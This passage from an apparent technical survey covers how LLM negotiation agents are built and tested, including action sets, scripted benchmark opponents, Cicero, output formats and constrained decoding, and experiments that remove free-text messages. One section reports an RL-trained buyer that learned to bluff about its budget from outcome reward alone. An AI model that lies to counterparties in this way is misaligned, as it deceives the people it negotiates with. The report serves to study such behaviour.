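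Some designs split the decision between a language model and a random draw. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a selling agent that thousands of people tried on Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. A language model chooses one of seven actions, such as making a counter-offer or refusing to go lower. If the action needs a price, the system draws one at random from a range that depends on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's minimum. A model then writes the message, using a randomly chosen tactic such as humor, urgency or a free gift.

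In experiments, the full system raised the share of successful negotiations from 55.3% to 69.3%. Most of the increase seems to come from a separate component that works out the buyer's current offer from the chat. Adding only that component raised the success rate to 68.2%, while adding only the choice of actions raised it to 56.1%. The random tactics carry a risk that the price bounds don't cover, because a message offering a free gift changes the deal without changing the price.

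### A simulated opponent with scripted decisions

The same arrangement is useful for testing agents. When two language models negotiate, a poor result may come from the agent being tested or from an unpredictable opponent. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang et al., May 2026) removes that uncertainty by using an opponent whose decisions come from known formulas.

Before each negotiation, the software draws the opponent's reservation price, its urgency and its stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The tested agent sees none of these. When the agent makes an offer, the software takes the following steps:

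1. It decides whether to accept. The opponent never accepts a price beyond its limit. Within the limit, the chance of acceptance rises with the quality of the offer, the opponent's urgency and the approach of the deadline. It also depends on how fast the agent has been conceding.
2. If the opponent does not accept, it may walk away, but only in the second half of the talks and only if the agent's offer is beyond its limit.
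3. Otherwise, it makes a counter-offer by moving part of the way toward its limit, with some random noise. A seller of the desk who last asked $110, has a limit of $80 and concedes 20% of the remaining distance would ask 110 − 0.2 × 30 = $104.
4. The software then draws a tone for the message (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (conceding, holding firm or applying pressure).
5. GPT-5.2 writes a message with that tone and posture. It cannot change the decision or the price.

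Because the words come last, the researchers could vary them without changing the rules behind the prices. They built two pairs of opponents. The opponents in each pair used the same pricing rules, but one sent messages that gave reliable hints about its stance, while the other sent neutral ones. A good negotiator should do at least as well with the hints as without them, since it can ignore them.

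All 13 models did worse with messages. The share of the available gain they captured fell by 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. The drop was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to warm messages, which led agents to concede too much, and to pressure, which also made them bargain badly. When the researchers replaced the abstract goods with real Amazon products and their price histories, the drop shrank for all 11 models they retested. An agent with a solid reference price may have less reason to react to tone.

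Claude Opus 4.6 still had the best overall result, capturing 69.4% of the available gain, or about 76% of what the calculated optimal strategy would have earned. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, captured 18.9%, less than the 38.7% captured by a simple rule that gave up 30% of the remaining distance with each offer. More information did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of its gap to the optimum even when the researchers gave it the exact odds of each hidden reservation price, urgency and stance.

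These experiments compare informative messages with neutral ones, so they don't show what would happen without messages. They also test only how the opponent's messages affect the agent, not the reverse. The opponent's formulas for accepting and pricing use the agent's offers but not its arguments, so an agent gains nothing in this benchmark from being persuasive.

### Cicero's messages and planned moves

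The action that guides a message is usually a price in a sale, but in the board game Diplomacy it can be a whole plan. Seven players negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret and then reveal them all at once. Promises aren't binding, so a player who has agreed to support an attack can join the defense instead.

Cicero, which Meta AI introduced in 2022, reached human-level play in Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes it as a 2.7-billion-parameter language model combined with strategic planning algorithms. The planning algorithms chose moves, and the language model received them as part of its input when it wrote to other players. If the plan was to help France attack, for instance, the message to France could offer that help.

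In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who took part in Cicero's development, explains that Cicero generally did not lie about what it was doing because its messages followed its plans. He says the reason for this design was strategic. The same seven players deal with one another throughout a game, and one who breaks a promise may have trouble finding allies later. However, a message could match only the plan Cicero had when it wrote the message. If the plan then changed, an honest message could turn out to be false, and the player who had relied on it would be no better off than if Cicero had lied.

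It is less clear that conversation helped Cicero win. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, totaling more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents but was poor at deception and persuasion, and the researchers concluded that it relied on strategy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* takes this as a sign that special training in communication may matter less than researchers had thought.

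Cicero may still have needed messages to win, since players who cannot talk have a harder time coordinating an attack. Meta built a separate system for Gunboat Diplomacy, a version of the game played without messages. But comparing the two systems cannot isolate what the messages added, because the games also differ.

### One model, rewarded only for the deal

Liu and colleagues, in April 2026, left the strategy, the wording and the action to a single model. Each reply combines private reasoning, a message and one of the five bracketed actions. A completed purchase earns the buyer

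R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is its budget, P is the price and C is the seller's cost. When the price is within the budget, this is the buyer's surplus share, and the vertical bars keep it negative when the price is above. Quitting earns zero, and a bid over budget or a formatting error earns −1. No part of the reward depends on what the messages contain.

At each training step, the buyer negotiated over 64 products, eight times each. The training method compared the eight attempts at each product and made the text of the better ones more likely. It treated each attempt as a whole, so a sentence that came before a cheap purchase became more likely along with the bids, whether or not the sentence had helped. The seller was an untrained copy of the same Qwen3-30B model and did not change during the 60 training steps, which covered about 31,000 negotiations.

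Liu and colleagues divide the buyer's development into four phases:

- **Steps 0–12:** The buyer, which had started by bidding close to its budget, learned to open much lower and got better prices.
- **Steps 12–20:** Its opening bids became so low that the seller kept refusing. The talks dragged on, and the agreement rate fell to its lowest point.
- **Steps 20–30:** The buyer raised its opening bids slightly, and the agreement rate recovered.
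- **Steps 30–60:** The opening bids fell again, but this time the agreement rate held at about 90%. The researchers attribute this to better persuasion.

On 128 products not seen in training, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.766, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning and 0.013 for the untrained model. The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 each reached agreement in about 92% of cases where a profitable deal was possible, but the trained buyer got better prices, keeping 84% of the gain in completed deals compared with GPT-5.4's 44%.

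Part of this advantage may come from familiarity with the practice seller. When GPT-5.4, a stronger opponent, was the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.408, still more than twice the 0.182 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same seller. Some of what the trained buyer had learned carried over, but it now reached agreement in only 75% of cases, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4.

This training could have ruined the buyer's language, as it did with the word-by-word agents of He and colleagues. The published transcripts are still fluent, perhaps because Liu and colleagues started with a far more capable model, paired it with a language-model seller that could respond to an argument, and prompted it to vary its sentences. However, they turned off the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model's language and report no ratings of how natural the messages seemed, so a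 few good transcripts aren't enough to show how well the buyer's language survived training.

One of those transcripts is a negotiation over a cologne listed at $70. The seller's cost was $23.24 and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted, which left the buyer with no gain. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and finally bid $30, saying "I can go no higher." That was false, because its budget was $26 higher, but the seller agreed. The trained buyer kept 79% of the available gain.

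Nobody had rewarded the model for pressure or bluffing. The 2017 agents that learned to feign interest in worthless items had similarly developed deception from a reward for the outcome alone. If a company trains a negotiator on profit and false statements tend to come before good deals, training can make those statements more common even though the reward isn't for making them. A designer who wants honest messages therefore has to check for honesty separately.

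The transcript is weaker evidence that the bluff caused the low price. The seller had answered the opening bid of $10 by saying it could not go below $30, so the buyer's final bid was a price the seller had already named. The seller might well have accepted that bid without a message. In its private reasoning, the seller noted that the buyer had "capped" its offer at $30, but also that the price was profitable.

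The same doubt applies to the fourth phase. As training continued, the buyer's messages, its opening bids and the timing of its concessions could all change together. The buyer could also have opened lower without losing deals simply because it had learned how far this particular seller would concede. Xia and colleagues' formula had already shown that a better schedule of bids can greatly improve a buyer's results without any training. The experiment shows that persuasive wording can develop when only the outcome is rewarded, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.766 depends on that wording.

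To find out, the researchers would need to train a second buyer with the same reward but no messages, and also test the first buyer with its messages deleted. They would also have to decide whether the seller may still write. In the cologne sale, the seller's formal action was a rejection both times it named a price, so its figures of $30 and $35 appeared only in its messages. Removing text from both sides would therefore remove both the buyer's bluff and the prices the buyer used to decide what to aim for.

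## Choosing an output format and leaving room to reason

A designer who takes away a negotiator's free-text messages usually also imposes an output format. An agent that used to write "I could do $95 and pick it up today" now has to return `{"action": "offer", "price": 95}`. It can no longer mention the pickup, and it has to write its offer as JSON. If its results get worse, either restriction could be the cause.

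The output format can be chosen separately from the set of allowed actions. An agent with five possible moves has the same five whether it writes `[REJECT]` or "I reject your offer". An agent that must reply in JSON can still write any text it needs to in a free-text `message` field.

### Five ways to get a move that software can read

| Method | What the developer does | What the software can count on | Where the model can reason first |
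|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Tells the model to end its reply with a marker such as `[BUY] $95` | Nothing; the model may forget the tag | Anywhere before the tag |
| Prompted JSON | Describes the required fields in the prompt | Nothing | In an early field, or before the JSON |
| JSON mode | Switches on a provider's setting | Usually valid JSON, but not the right fields | In an early field, if the model puts one there |
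| Forced tool call | Requires the model to answer by calling a tool such as `make_offer` | A call to that tool | Often only inside the call, unless the model has a separate reasoning phase |
| Constrained decoding | Blocks every next token that would break the required form | The right form, if the model finishes before its length limit | Wherever the required form leaves space |

Providers can train a model to follow a schema, which is a description of the required fields, and also block tokens (words or pieces of words) that don't fit it. OpenAI does both with GPT-4o, according to *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

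### When one move disappears

Suppose the seller of the desk asks $100, and the buyer's agent would respond with a question with probability 0.45, an offer with 0.30, an acceptance with 0.15, a rejection with 0.07 and a decision to quit with 0.03. The designer then bars questions. In the simplest case, the other four moves keep their proportions. Their probabilities add up to 0.55, so the chance of an offer rises to 0.30/0.55 = 0.545 and the chance of an acceptance to 0.15/0.55 = 0.273. Offers are still twice as likely as acceptances. *AdapTrack* (2025) aims to preserve the ratio between any two allowed outputs under any restriction on output.

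Even this neutral adjustment raises the buyer's rate of accepting $100 from 15% to 27%, although the price is the same and the buyer has no new information. If the buyer often asked questions to put off a decision, some of those delays are now purchases. Stating in the prompt that the buyer cannot ask questions may change the odds again, because the model then takes the restriction into account when it chooses a move.

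Constrained decoding can change the proportions because it works on one token at a time. Suppose the designer names the question `request` and the rejection `reject`, and the model starts both names with the token `re`. The software cannot block `re`, since that token could still lead to a legal rejection. The model therefore writes `re` with probability 0.45 + 0.07 = 0.52. The software then blocks `quest`, which leaves `ject` as the only way to continue.

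| Move | Before the ban | After the ban, proportions kept | After the ban, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `request` | 45% | – | – |
| `offer` | 30% | 54.5% | 30% |
| `accept` | 15% | 27.3% | 15% |
| `reject` | 7% | 12.7% | 52% |
| `quit` | 3% | 5.5% | 3% |

The buyer now rejects more than half the time because two action names begin with the same token. If the designer had named the question action `ask`, and no other name began with the same token, the software would have blocked that action at the first step and the other actions would have kept their relative probabilities. A name's ordinary meaning may also influence a model, so an agent might use `walk_away` less readily than `quit`. A designer can check this by running the same negotiations with each name.

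Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give a cleaner example of the same effect. A model writes strings of five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the rules allow only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Each of the 17 legal strings should come up 1/17 of the time. But with token-by-token blocking, 00000 comes up half the time, because the model starts with 0 half the time and must then finish 00000. The example comes from Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, who tried the same rules on Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked it for a binary string ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time without blocking and 30% with it.

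The exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unrestricted model would go on to complete a legal output. For `re` that chance is 0.07/0.52. Calculating it for long outputs takes too much computation, so Özgü and colleagues train a small program to estimate it. On database queries and logic formulas, their best versions came four to five times closer to the correct odds than plain blocking, and took at most 1.25 times as long. A negotiator with five short action names may not need such a program. If the developer can read the model's probabilities, software can calculate the probability of each full name and draw from the legal ones.

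### Does a required format make a model reason worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a set format, and distorted odds were one suspected cause. On school-level word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 76% in ordinary text to 49% in JSON with prescribed fields, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 87% to 23%. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. In JSON without prescribed fields, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75% and Claude 3 Haiku 87%, so the brackets and quotation marks had almost no effect on their accuracy.

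One test suggests that JSON mode lowered scores because models gave their answers before reasoning. The models had to join the last letters of several names, and in JSON mode all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies put the answer field before the reason field. A language model writes from left to right, so reasons that come after the answer cannot improve it. When Tam and colleagues let models answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format, most scored about as well as in free text. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a list, JSON mode often matched free text and sometimes beat it.

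In *Say What You Mean* (November 2024), Kurt objected that the comparison was unfair. He works for .txt, a company built on structured generation, so he had an interest in the result, but he published his code. He found that one of the JSON prompts told the model to use "the tool" without naming the tool or the fields, or mentioning JSON. With better-matched prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better in the structured format on all three reasoning tasks, for example 77% against 73% on the last-letters task. Kurt also rescored the same recorded free-text answers with different extraction programs. The score was 35% with a strict program and 61% with a more flexible one, a bigger gap than many of the effects in dispute.

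Yuan and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on eight tasks and found that format had a significant effect in three of 24 combinations of task and format. In one of those three, the structured answers were better. They report the result as no significant effect in 43 of 48 cases because they judged each combination at two levels of significance. Smaller models were more sensitive to format. The effect also depends on how a model was trained. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo compared 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have only learned to continue text, but often hurt models trained to follow instructions on tasks that required them to write. Negotiating agents nearly always use models trained to follow instructions.

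*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026) reports the most useful experiment for locating the cause. It tested six downloadable models on the same problems with free-text answers, with a requested format, and with that request enforced by constrained decoding. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but the models did not solve any more problems. The structured answers were usually shorter, by a median of 162 tokens, and correct answers most often became wrong where the format changed the length of the reply the most.

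Lee and colleagues tried two remedies, both of which let the model reason before it formats its answer. Answering freely and converting the answer afterwards raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over answering directly in the format. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised it by 9.2 points, but significantly lowered accuracy in 11 of 72 comparisons, against 2 of 72 for conversion.

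### What a forced tool call leaves out

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) studied the question in a setup closer to how companies build agents. In June 2026, Fan compared four ways of having GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answer the same 100 competition mathematics problems.

| How the model had to answer | Correct | Median tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
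| Prompted JSON with a long list of fields | 34% | 852 |
| Forced tool call | 10% | 328 |

The nine-point drop in JSON mode was not statistically significant, but the other two drops were. When forced to call the tool, the model filled in the arguments without writing any reasoning first. When Fan made the tool optional, GPT-4o-mini used it on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o, the larger model, often wrote out its reasoning and called the tool in the same reply. It also scored 57%, about the same as in free text.

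Even a very simple output format can hurt a model's performance if it leaves no room to reason. GPT-4o scored 17% when its JSON had room only for the answer, compared with 56% in free text. With one extra field for reasoning, it scored 59%. An agent that must answer with a bare `offer(price=95)` faces much the same constraint.

Missing reasoning does not explain the 34%, though, because GPT-4o-mini wrote more with the long list of fields than it did in free text and still got far fewer problems right. To check whether the longer instructions were to blame, Fan wrote a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis without a required format. Averaged over three runs, the model scored 62% with a short prompt, 54% with the detailed prose and 34% with the JSON. Fan suggests that keeping track of fields and brackets competes with the mathematics for a limited capacity. That fits the scores, but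 his schemas differed in length, number of fields and nesting, so it isn't clear which of these hurt the model.

Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 89% to 53% with the long schema, but 49% of those replies hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought its accuracy back up to 84%. GPT-4o-mini, which never hit the lower limit, gained only two points from the increase. Schema length also explains why Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5. Their schemas had just two fields, and Fan found no loss either with a similarly short schema.

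When the models reasoned first and formatted afterwards, Haiku recovered about 80% of what it had lost and GPT-4o-mini about 87%. These experiments suggest that lost or misplaced reasoning was the main cause of the severe drops, and that long schemas and short token limits made them worse. Token-by-token blocking seems to matter less for accuracy, although Fan did not test it.

Newer models are less affected, though not clearly immune. Yuan and colleagues found OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, consistently resilient. In Lee and colleagues' tests, three recent commercial models did about as well or better with a requested format as in free text. Fan found a drop from 96.2% to 91.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on harder competition problems, and a gap of only 2.3 points when the model could think at length first, but neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6,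 his main example of a model that copes easily with long schemas, scored 93% in one experiment and 60–63% when he repeated it later. He suspects a change on the provider's servers, but whatever the cause, a designer cannot assume that a harmless format will stay harmless.

Unusual formats can also lower a model's performance. GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score did not fall when Lee and colleagues constrained its output to JSON, but it fell by 59 points when they constrained it to XML, another common data format. The model filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." A developer who enforces a home-made notation such as `[BUY] $95` should check for the same problem.

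### From mathematics to bargaining

Most of this evidence comes from problems with one right answer. The desk buyer needs only subtraction to decide whether $95 is worth accepting, and on easy word problems none of Fan's four models lost more than four points when answering in JSON. Deciding whether to accept a pending offer also resembles the classification tasks on which a fixed list of answers sometimes helped. A counter-offer on a car with ten negotiable terms is more like the hard math problems, because the agent has to weigh the terms against each other before it writes the first one. The losses should therefore be larger in complex contracts, but the size of a drop on competition problems is little help in estimating how many dollars a negotiator would lose.

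Lee and colleagues warn against overextending their results. They studied formats that change only how an answer looks, while a list of permitted actions also limits what the answer can be. In the one direct comparison of free text and structured messages described earlier, Albayaydh and Zhao's agents did slightly better with structured messages, though the prompts were not matched.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tested a planning template in negotiations over a car. Before each offer, both agents had to name a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and the resulting package. When each side knew the other's priorities, the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% without the template to 20% with it, and the deals were no more efficient. With 100 negotiations per condition, a gap that size could be chance. The rate varied about as much when the same condition,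 with uninformed agents and no template, was run in two experiments, at 13% in one and 5% in the other. The results therefore show no clear benefit from the template and only weak evidence of harm.

For a negotiator, it is safest to leave the private reasoning free and restrict only the move that follows. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, do this within a single reply. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and constrained decoding starts there. A designer who has to use one JSON object can get part of the benefit by putting a reasoning field before the action. The software must then remove the reasoning before it forwards the move, or the seller will see that the buyer can pay up to $120.

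### Instructions that come with the format

A prompt that explains a format tends to contain bargaining advice as well. For example, in the car study, whose researchers published their prompts, the instructions an agent receives each turn depend on how far the talks have gone.

| Turns | Is there a complete offer? | Instruction to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | No | Discuss preferences, and list in the JSON only the terms mentioned in the message |
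| 6 onward | No | Propose a complete deal |
| 6–15 | Yes | Accept, or list only the terms to change |
| 16–30 | Yes | Converge; any deal above the reservation value is better than none |
| 31 onward | Yes | Accept if the offer is above the reservation value; otherwise make one final counter-offer |

If the agent leaves out a term, the software copies it from the other side's previous offer. Suppose the seller has proposed a sedan for $40,000 with delivery in 28 days and no warranty. The buyer writes "Could you do $36,000?" and lists only the price. The software records an offer of $36,000 with delivery in 28 days and no warranty. If the seller accepts, the buyer has bought a car without a warranty, though it may have meant to discuss the warranty on the next turn.

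This saves the agent from repeating ten terms, and people often bargain this way. But it gives the first complete offer a lasting advantage, because each of its terms stands until someone uses part of a turn to change it. It also makes the record harder to interpret, because a researcher comparing successive offers will see the buyer concede on delivery and warranty when the buyer may not have considered either. The software could instead show the agent the completed offer and ask for confirmation, or at least log which terms the agent wrote and which the software supplied.

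In this study, an agent's reservation value is the value of the worst contract within its permitted ranges, so from turn 31 an agent that follows the prompt accepts anything even slightly better than that contract. A buyer whose price range runs up to $45,000 should take $44,000, even if every other term is as bad as its range allows. The prompt also tells both sides from the start that making a deal is important. The agreement rate therefore partly measures how well the agents follow these instructions, and an opponent that knew about them could hold out until turn 31.

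The researchers could have put the same advice in a free-text prompt, because none of it comes from JSON itself. But a designer who replaces a free-text prompt with a ready-made structured one may also import a deadline, a preference for agreement and a rule for missing terms. Fan's matched prose prompt is the right example to follow for a fair test, because it gives the same advice as the structured prompt and differs only in form.

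### Moves the software cannot read

Some replies will still be malformed. On Tam and colleagues' word problems, 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies and 23% of Llama 3 8B's failed to parse, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's almost all parsed. Current models do much better, but they can fail on any turn of a negotiation. If 5% of an agent's turns are malformed, about 26% of its six-turn negotiations will include at least one malformed turn.

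The software can discard an illegal reply and ask again. If it repeats exactly the same prompt until it gets a legal move, the accepted moves keep the proportions they had among legal replies, which token-by-token blocking does not guarantee. But the agent still favors moves that are easy to write. Suppose it would make a detailed counter-offer 60% of the time and accept 40% of the time, and it garbles a fifth of its counter-offers. After retries, it accepts about 45% of the time. Retrying with an error message has a different effect, because the message can give the agent useful advice, such as a reminder that its bid was over budget.

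In repair, a program or a second model turns an invalid reply into a valid one. When Tam and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku reformat broken replies, scores in JSON and YAML, a similar data format, improved. Adding a missing bracket is safe, but turning "Fine, $95 if you include the lamp" into `accept` is much riskier, because it drops a condition and binds the buyer to a deal it did not offer. Repair can also inflate a weak agent's score, because part of that score reflects the repairing model's work.

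A forfeit ends the talks with no deal, and a penalty also subtracts points, as Liu and colleagues' training does with its score of −1. Both give an agent a reason to write correctly, but the score then reflects clerical errors as well as bargaining skill. Some researchers leave failed negotiations out of the average. That hides the errors and removes a larger share of long negotiations than short ones, because long negotiations offer more chances to fail. The long ones are also often the difficult ones.

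How an evaluation scores malformed replies can change which agent comes out ahead. Suppose agent A averages 0.40 of the available gain when its replies are readable, but one negotiation in ten breaks down over a malformed reply. Agent B averages 0.37 and never sends a malformed reply. Agent A leads if the evaluation excludes the failed negotiations, but if it counts them as zero, A's average falls to 0.36 and B leads.

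| Treatment of failed negotiations | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the average | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Forfeit, scored as 0 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Penalty, scored as −1 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

A company choosing an agent to use unattended would probably want B, while a researcher studying how well models bargain might be more interested in A. If the published results include the number of malformed replies alongside the score, both can work out which agent suits their purpose.

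## Testing what is lost when the words are removed

Once software can read every move, a designer can measure what the messages add by running the same negotiations with and without them. In one condition, the desk buyer returns private reasoning, an offer of $95 and a message, and in the other it returns only the reasoning and the offer. The items, reservation prices, models, round limit and bargaining advice stay the same.

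A difference between the prompts can easily outweigh the effect of removing the words. *LLM Rationalis?* tested small OpenAI models bargaining over a house in six scenarios, each with and without a description of the house and the sale prices of neighboring houses. Adding that information raised GPT-4.1-mini's median price by $5,000 to $8,800 in every scenario, although the bargaining range was only $10,000 wide. A researcher who shortened the prompt while removing the messages could mistake a change of that size for the effect of removing the text.

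Both arms should also use the same random draws. If the text arm happened to get more sales with a wide bargaining range, it would probably reach more agreements for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues gave all 13 of their models the same 1,800 negotiations, and a text-removal test can reuse its draws across both arms.

The designer must also decide which side to stop from writing free text. A marketplace can remove messages from both sides, but a company that restricts its own buyer will still meet sellers that can write freely. A complete test therefore has four arms: both sides write, only the buyer writes, only the seller writes, or neither writes. The experiments below removed text from both sides, so they are most relevant to the marketplace's decision.

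Prices may still carry signals after the sentences are removed, like the round numbers of the online sellers described earlier. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) compared natural language, silence and number-only channels in four standard games. The agents' numbers formed stable, non-random patterns only when the prompt told them to communicate that way. Most price negotiators get no such instruction, but an agent that can bid $95.37 could encode a message in the cents, which an agent limited to whole dollars could not do.

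### People bargaining over a house

In *Language of Bargaining*, Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023) compared how people bargain using numbers and using speech. They adapted a classroom exercise in which the buyer will pay up to $235,000 for a house and the seller will take no less than $225,000. Both sides knew the asking price of $240,000 and the prices of three similar houses. Each person earned a $1 bonus for every $1,000 by which the price beat their limit, up to $10, and no bonus without a deal. Anyone who revealed their limit forfeited their earnings.

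Participants bargained twice in the same role, with a different partner each time. In one round, they could only enter a number on a web page or accept the other side's number. In the other, they talked over an audio call. Each round lasted at most 15 minutes. About half the sessions began with the numeric round, and the researchers found no effect of the order.

| | Numbers only | Speech |
|---|---|---|
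| Negotiations | 230 | 178 |
| Agreement rate | 90.0% | 97.2% |
| Average agreed price | $229,900 | $229,800 |
| Standard deviation of agreed prices | $10,400 | $3,100 |
| New offers per negotiation | 17.9 | 6.1 |
| Repeated offers per negotiation | 11.3 | 1.6 |
| Average duration | 9.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

The average price was nearly the same whether or not people could talk, but those who could talk finished sooner and agreed on much more uniform prices. The percentages work out to 23 failures among the numeric negotiations and 5 among the spoken ones.

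Some people in the numeric arm must have agreed to prices beyond their own limits. The standard deviation, which measures how far prices typically lie from their average, was $10,400, and it could not have exceeded $5,000 if every price had fallen between $225,000 and $235,000. A deal beyond their limit earned them no bonus, but neither did failing to agree, so they had little financial reason to avoid it. The 90% agreement rate therefore includes some deals that one side should have refused. A few extreme prices can inflate a standard deviation, but the researchers also found a wider spread with a rank-based test, which extreme values affect less.

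Part of the difference may come from the small set of actions. Heddaya and colleagues describe repeating an offer as uncooperative, but on the numeric page people could reject an offer only by entering a number, so anyone who wanted to hold firm had to type their old price again. A `reject` button might have eliminated many of the 11.3 repeated offers without adding any language.

The experiment also changed more than whether people could use words. Unlike people typing numbers, people on a call could hear each other's tone and respond at once. The callers also had no formal offer to click, so annotators had to find the point of agreement in the transcript. In the earlier terms, the experiment compared text only with actions only, but most designers of software agents choose between actions with text and actions alone. A closer test of that choice would give both groups the same offer buttons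 and let one group type messages as well. The 2018 Craigslist study by He and colleagues had such an interface for people, but no group without chat.

Bargainers may use words beyond the offer itself to bring up personal ties and circumstances. Dindaroglu and Ertac (2024), in *An empirical study of sequential offer bargaining during the Festival of Sacrifice*, followed buyers around a sheep market in Izmir, Turkey, and recorded their offers and what they talked about. Sales were more likely when the buyer mentioned coming from the seller's hometown or having bought from the seller before. Sellers also made larger concessions to buyers who mentioned an earlier purchase or a limited budget. However, the study did not assign buyers to talk or stay silent, so the talk may not have caused these differences. Buyers who were already keen to buy may have talked more.

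The remark about a budget fits an experiment by Lee and Ames (2017), cited by Heddaya and colleagues, in which "I can't pay more" had more effect on a seller's view of what the buyer would pay than "it's not worth more". An agent that can only bid cannot express this difference, because both sentences would come with the same bid. The bargaining rules can matter as well as the wording. Liang and Xu cite Haruvy, Katok and Pavlov (2020) as evidence that changing the protocol changes both efficiency and the division of the gain, even when the values stay the same.

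### The same house with four language models

In December 2025, *LLM Rationalis?* repeated the house exercise with four small OpenAI models. Each model played both sides of 100 negotiations. One condition allowed free text, and the other allowed only numeric offers. The researchers compared the results with Heddaya and colleagues' data on people.

| Negotiators | Median price with text or speech | Median price with numbers only |
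|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

No median price changed by more than $500. This is weak evidence that the text was useless, partly because two of the models already sold at the seller's limit of $225,000 with text. A seller that follows its instructions cannot go below that limit, so the median could hardly fall even if removing the messages made these sellers bargain worse. The tables also give no agreement rates, so they can't show whether the models agreed less often without text, as the people did without speech.

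The text condition was probably not purely text either. The paper's printed prompts, which come from its scenarios with stronger and weaker buyers and sellers, ask for a message, a true-or-false value for whether the agent thinks there is a deal, and the current offer. If the main experiment used the same fields, the models had a formal offer in both conditions, and the numeric condition removed only the message. Most designers need that comparison, but Heddaya and colleagues made a different one with people. The similar medians in the two studies therefore don't show that speech and typed messages have the same effect.

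The models may also have used the message field to reason, since it comes before the offer and three of the four models do not reason separately before they answer. Removing it could have made their offers worse for the reason given in the previous section, although the medians show no sign of this.

Some sellers revealed their reservation prices early in both conditions. A seller can reveal its limit with an opening price of $225,000 as easily as with a sentence, so a designer who removes text to protect private information still has to check whether the offers reveal it.

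The comparison with people is less reliable than the comparison between the two conditions. *LLM Rationalis?* lists about five offer rounds for people who exchanged only numbers, but Heddaya and colleagues counted about 29 new and repeated offers in the same kind of negotiation. The models are also small and old. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in 2024 and the other three in April 2025.

### Nine models with and without messages

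Liang and Xu ran a much larger test. In their game, the seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. The two bargain for up to ten rounds over a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40.

The researchers combined the two levels of demand, two choices of who makes the first offer, and four settings for how much each side loses by waiting, which makes 16 conditions. Each of nine models negotiated against a copy of itself 15 times per condition, for a total of 2,160 negotiations with messages (16 × 15 × 9). The researchers then ran another 2,160 without messages.

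In the text arm, agents sent each message with formal fields for the quantity, the payment and the decision, and had a separate field for private reasoning. In the other arm, they exchanged only numeric offers and decisions to accept or reject. Liang and Xu state that they held everything else constant, but they print only the text arm's prompts, so readers cannot check that agents in the numeric arm still had a field for private reasoning.

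Each cell in the table below gives the result with messages and then without. The last column shows the average efficiency of completed deals, which is efficiency divided by the agreement rate, because failed negotiations count as zero efficiency.

| Models | Agreement rate | Efficiency | Rounds | Efficiency of completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 98.9% / 96.4% | 95.4% / 92.8% | 2.98 / 3.15 | 96.5% / 96.3% |
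| Flagship | 100% / 100% | 98.9% / 98.3% | 3.25 / 3.23 | 98.9% / 98.3% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% / 98.8% | 96.4% / 92.5% | 2.93 / 3.39 | 96.5% / 93.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% / 90.6% | 91.0% / 87.7% | 2.75 / 2.81 | 94.0% / 96.8% |

Without messages, the number of failed negotiations rose from 24 to about 77. Roughly 45 of the 53 extra failures came from the baseline models, the oldest and weakest of the nine. The baseline models' completed deals were more efficient without text, perhaps because some negotiations that would have ended in poor contracts now ended without one. The mid-tier models had few failures but agreed on worse quantities. The flagship models lost only 0.6 points of efficiency.

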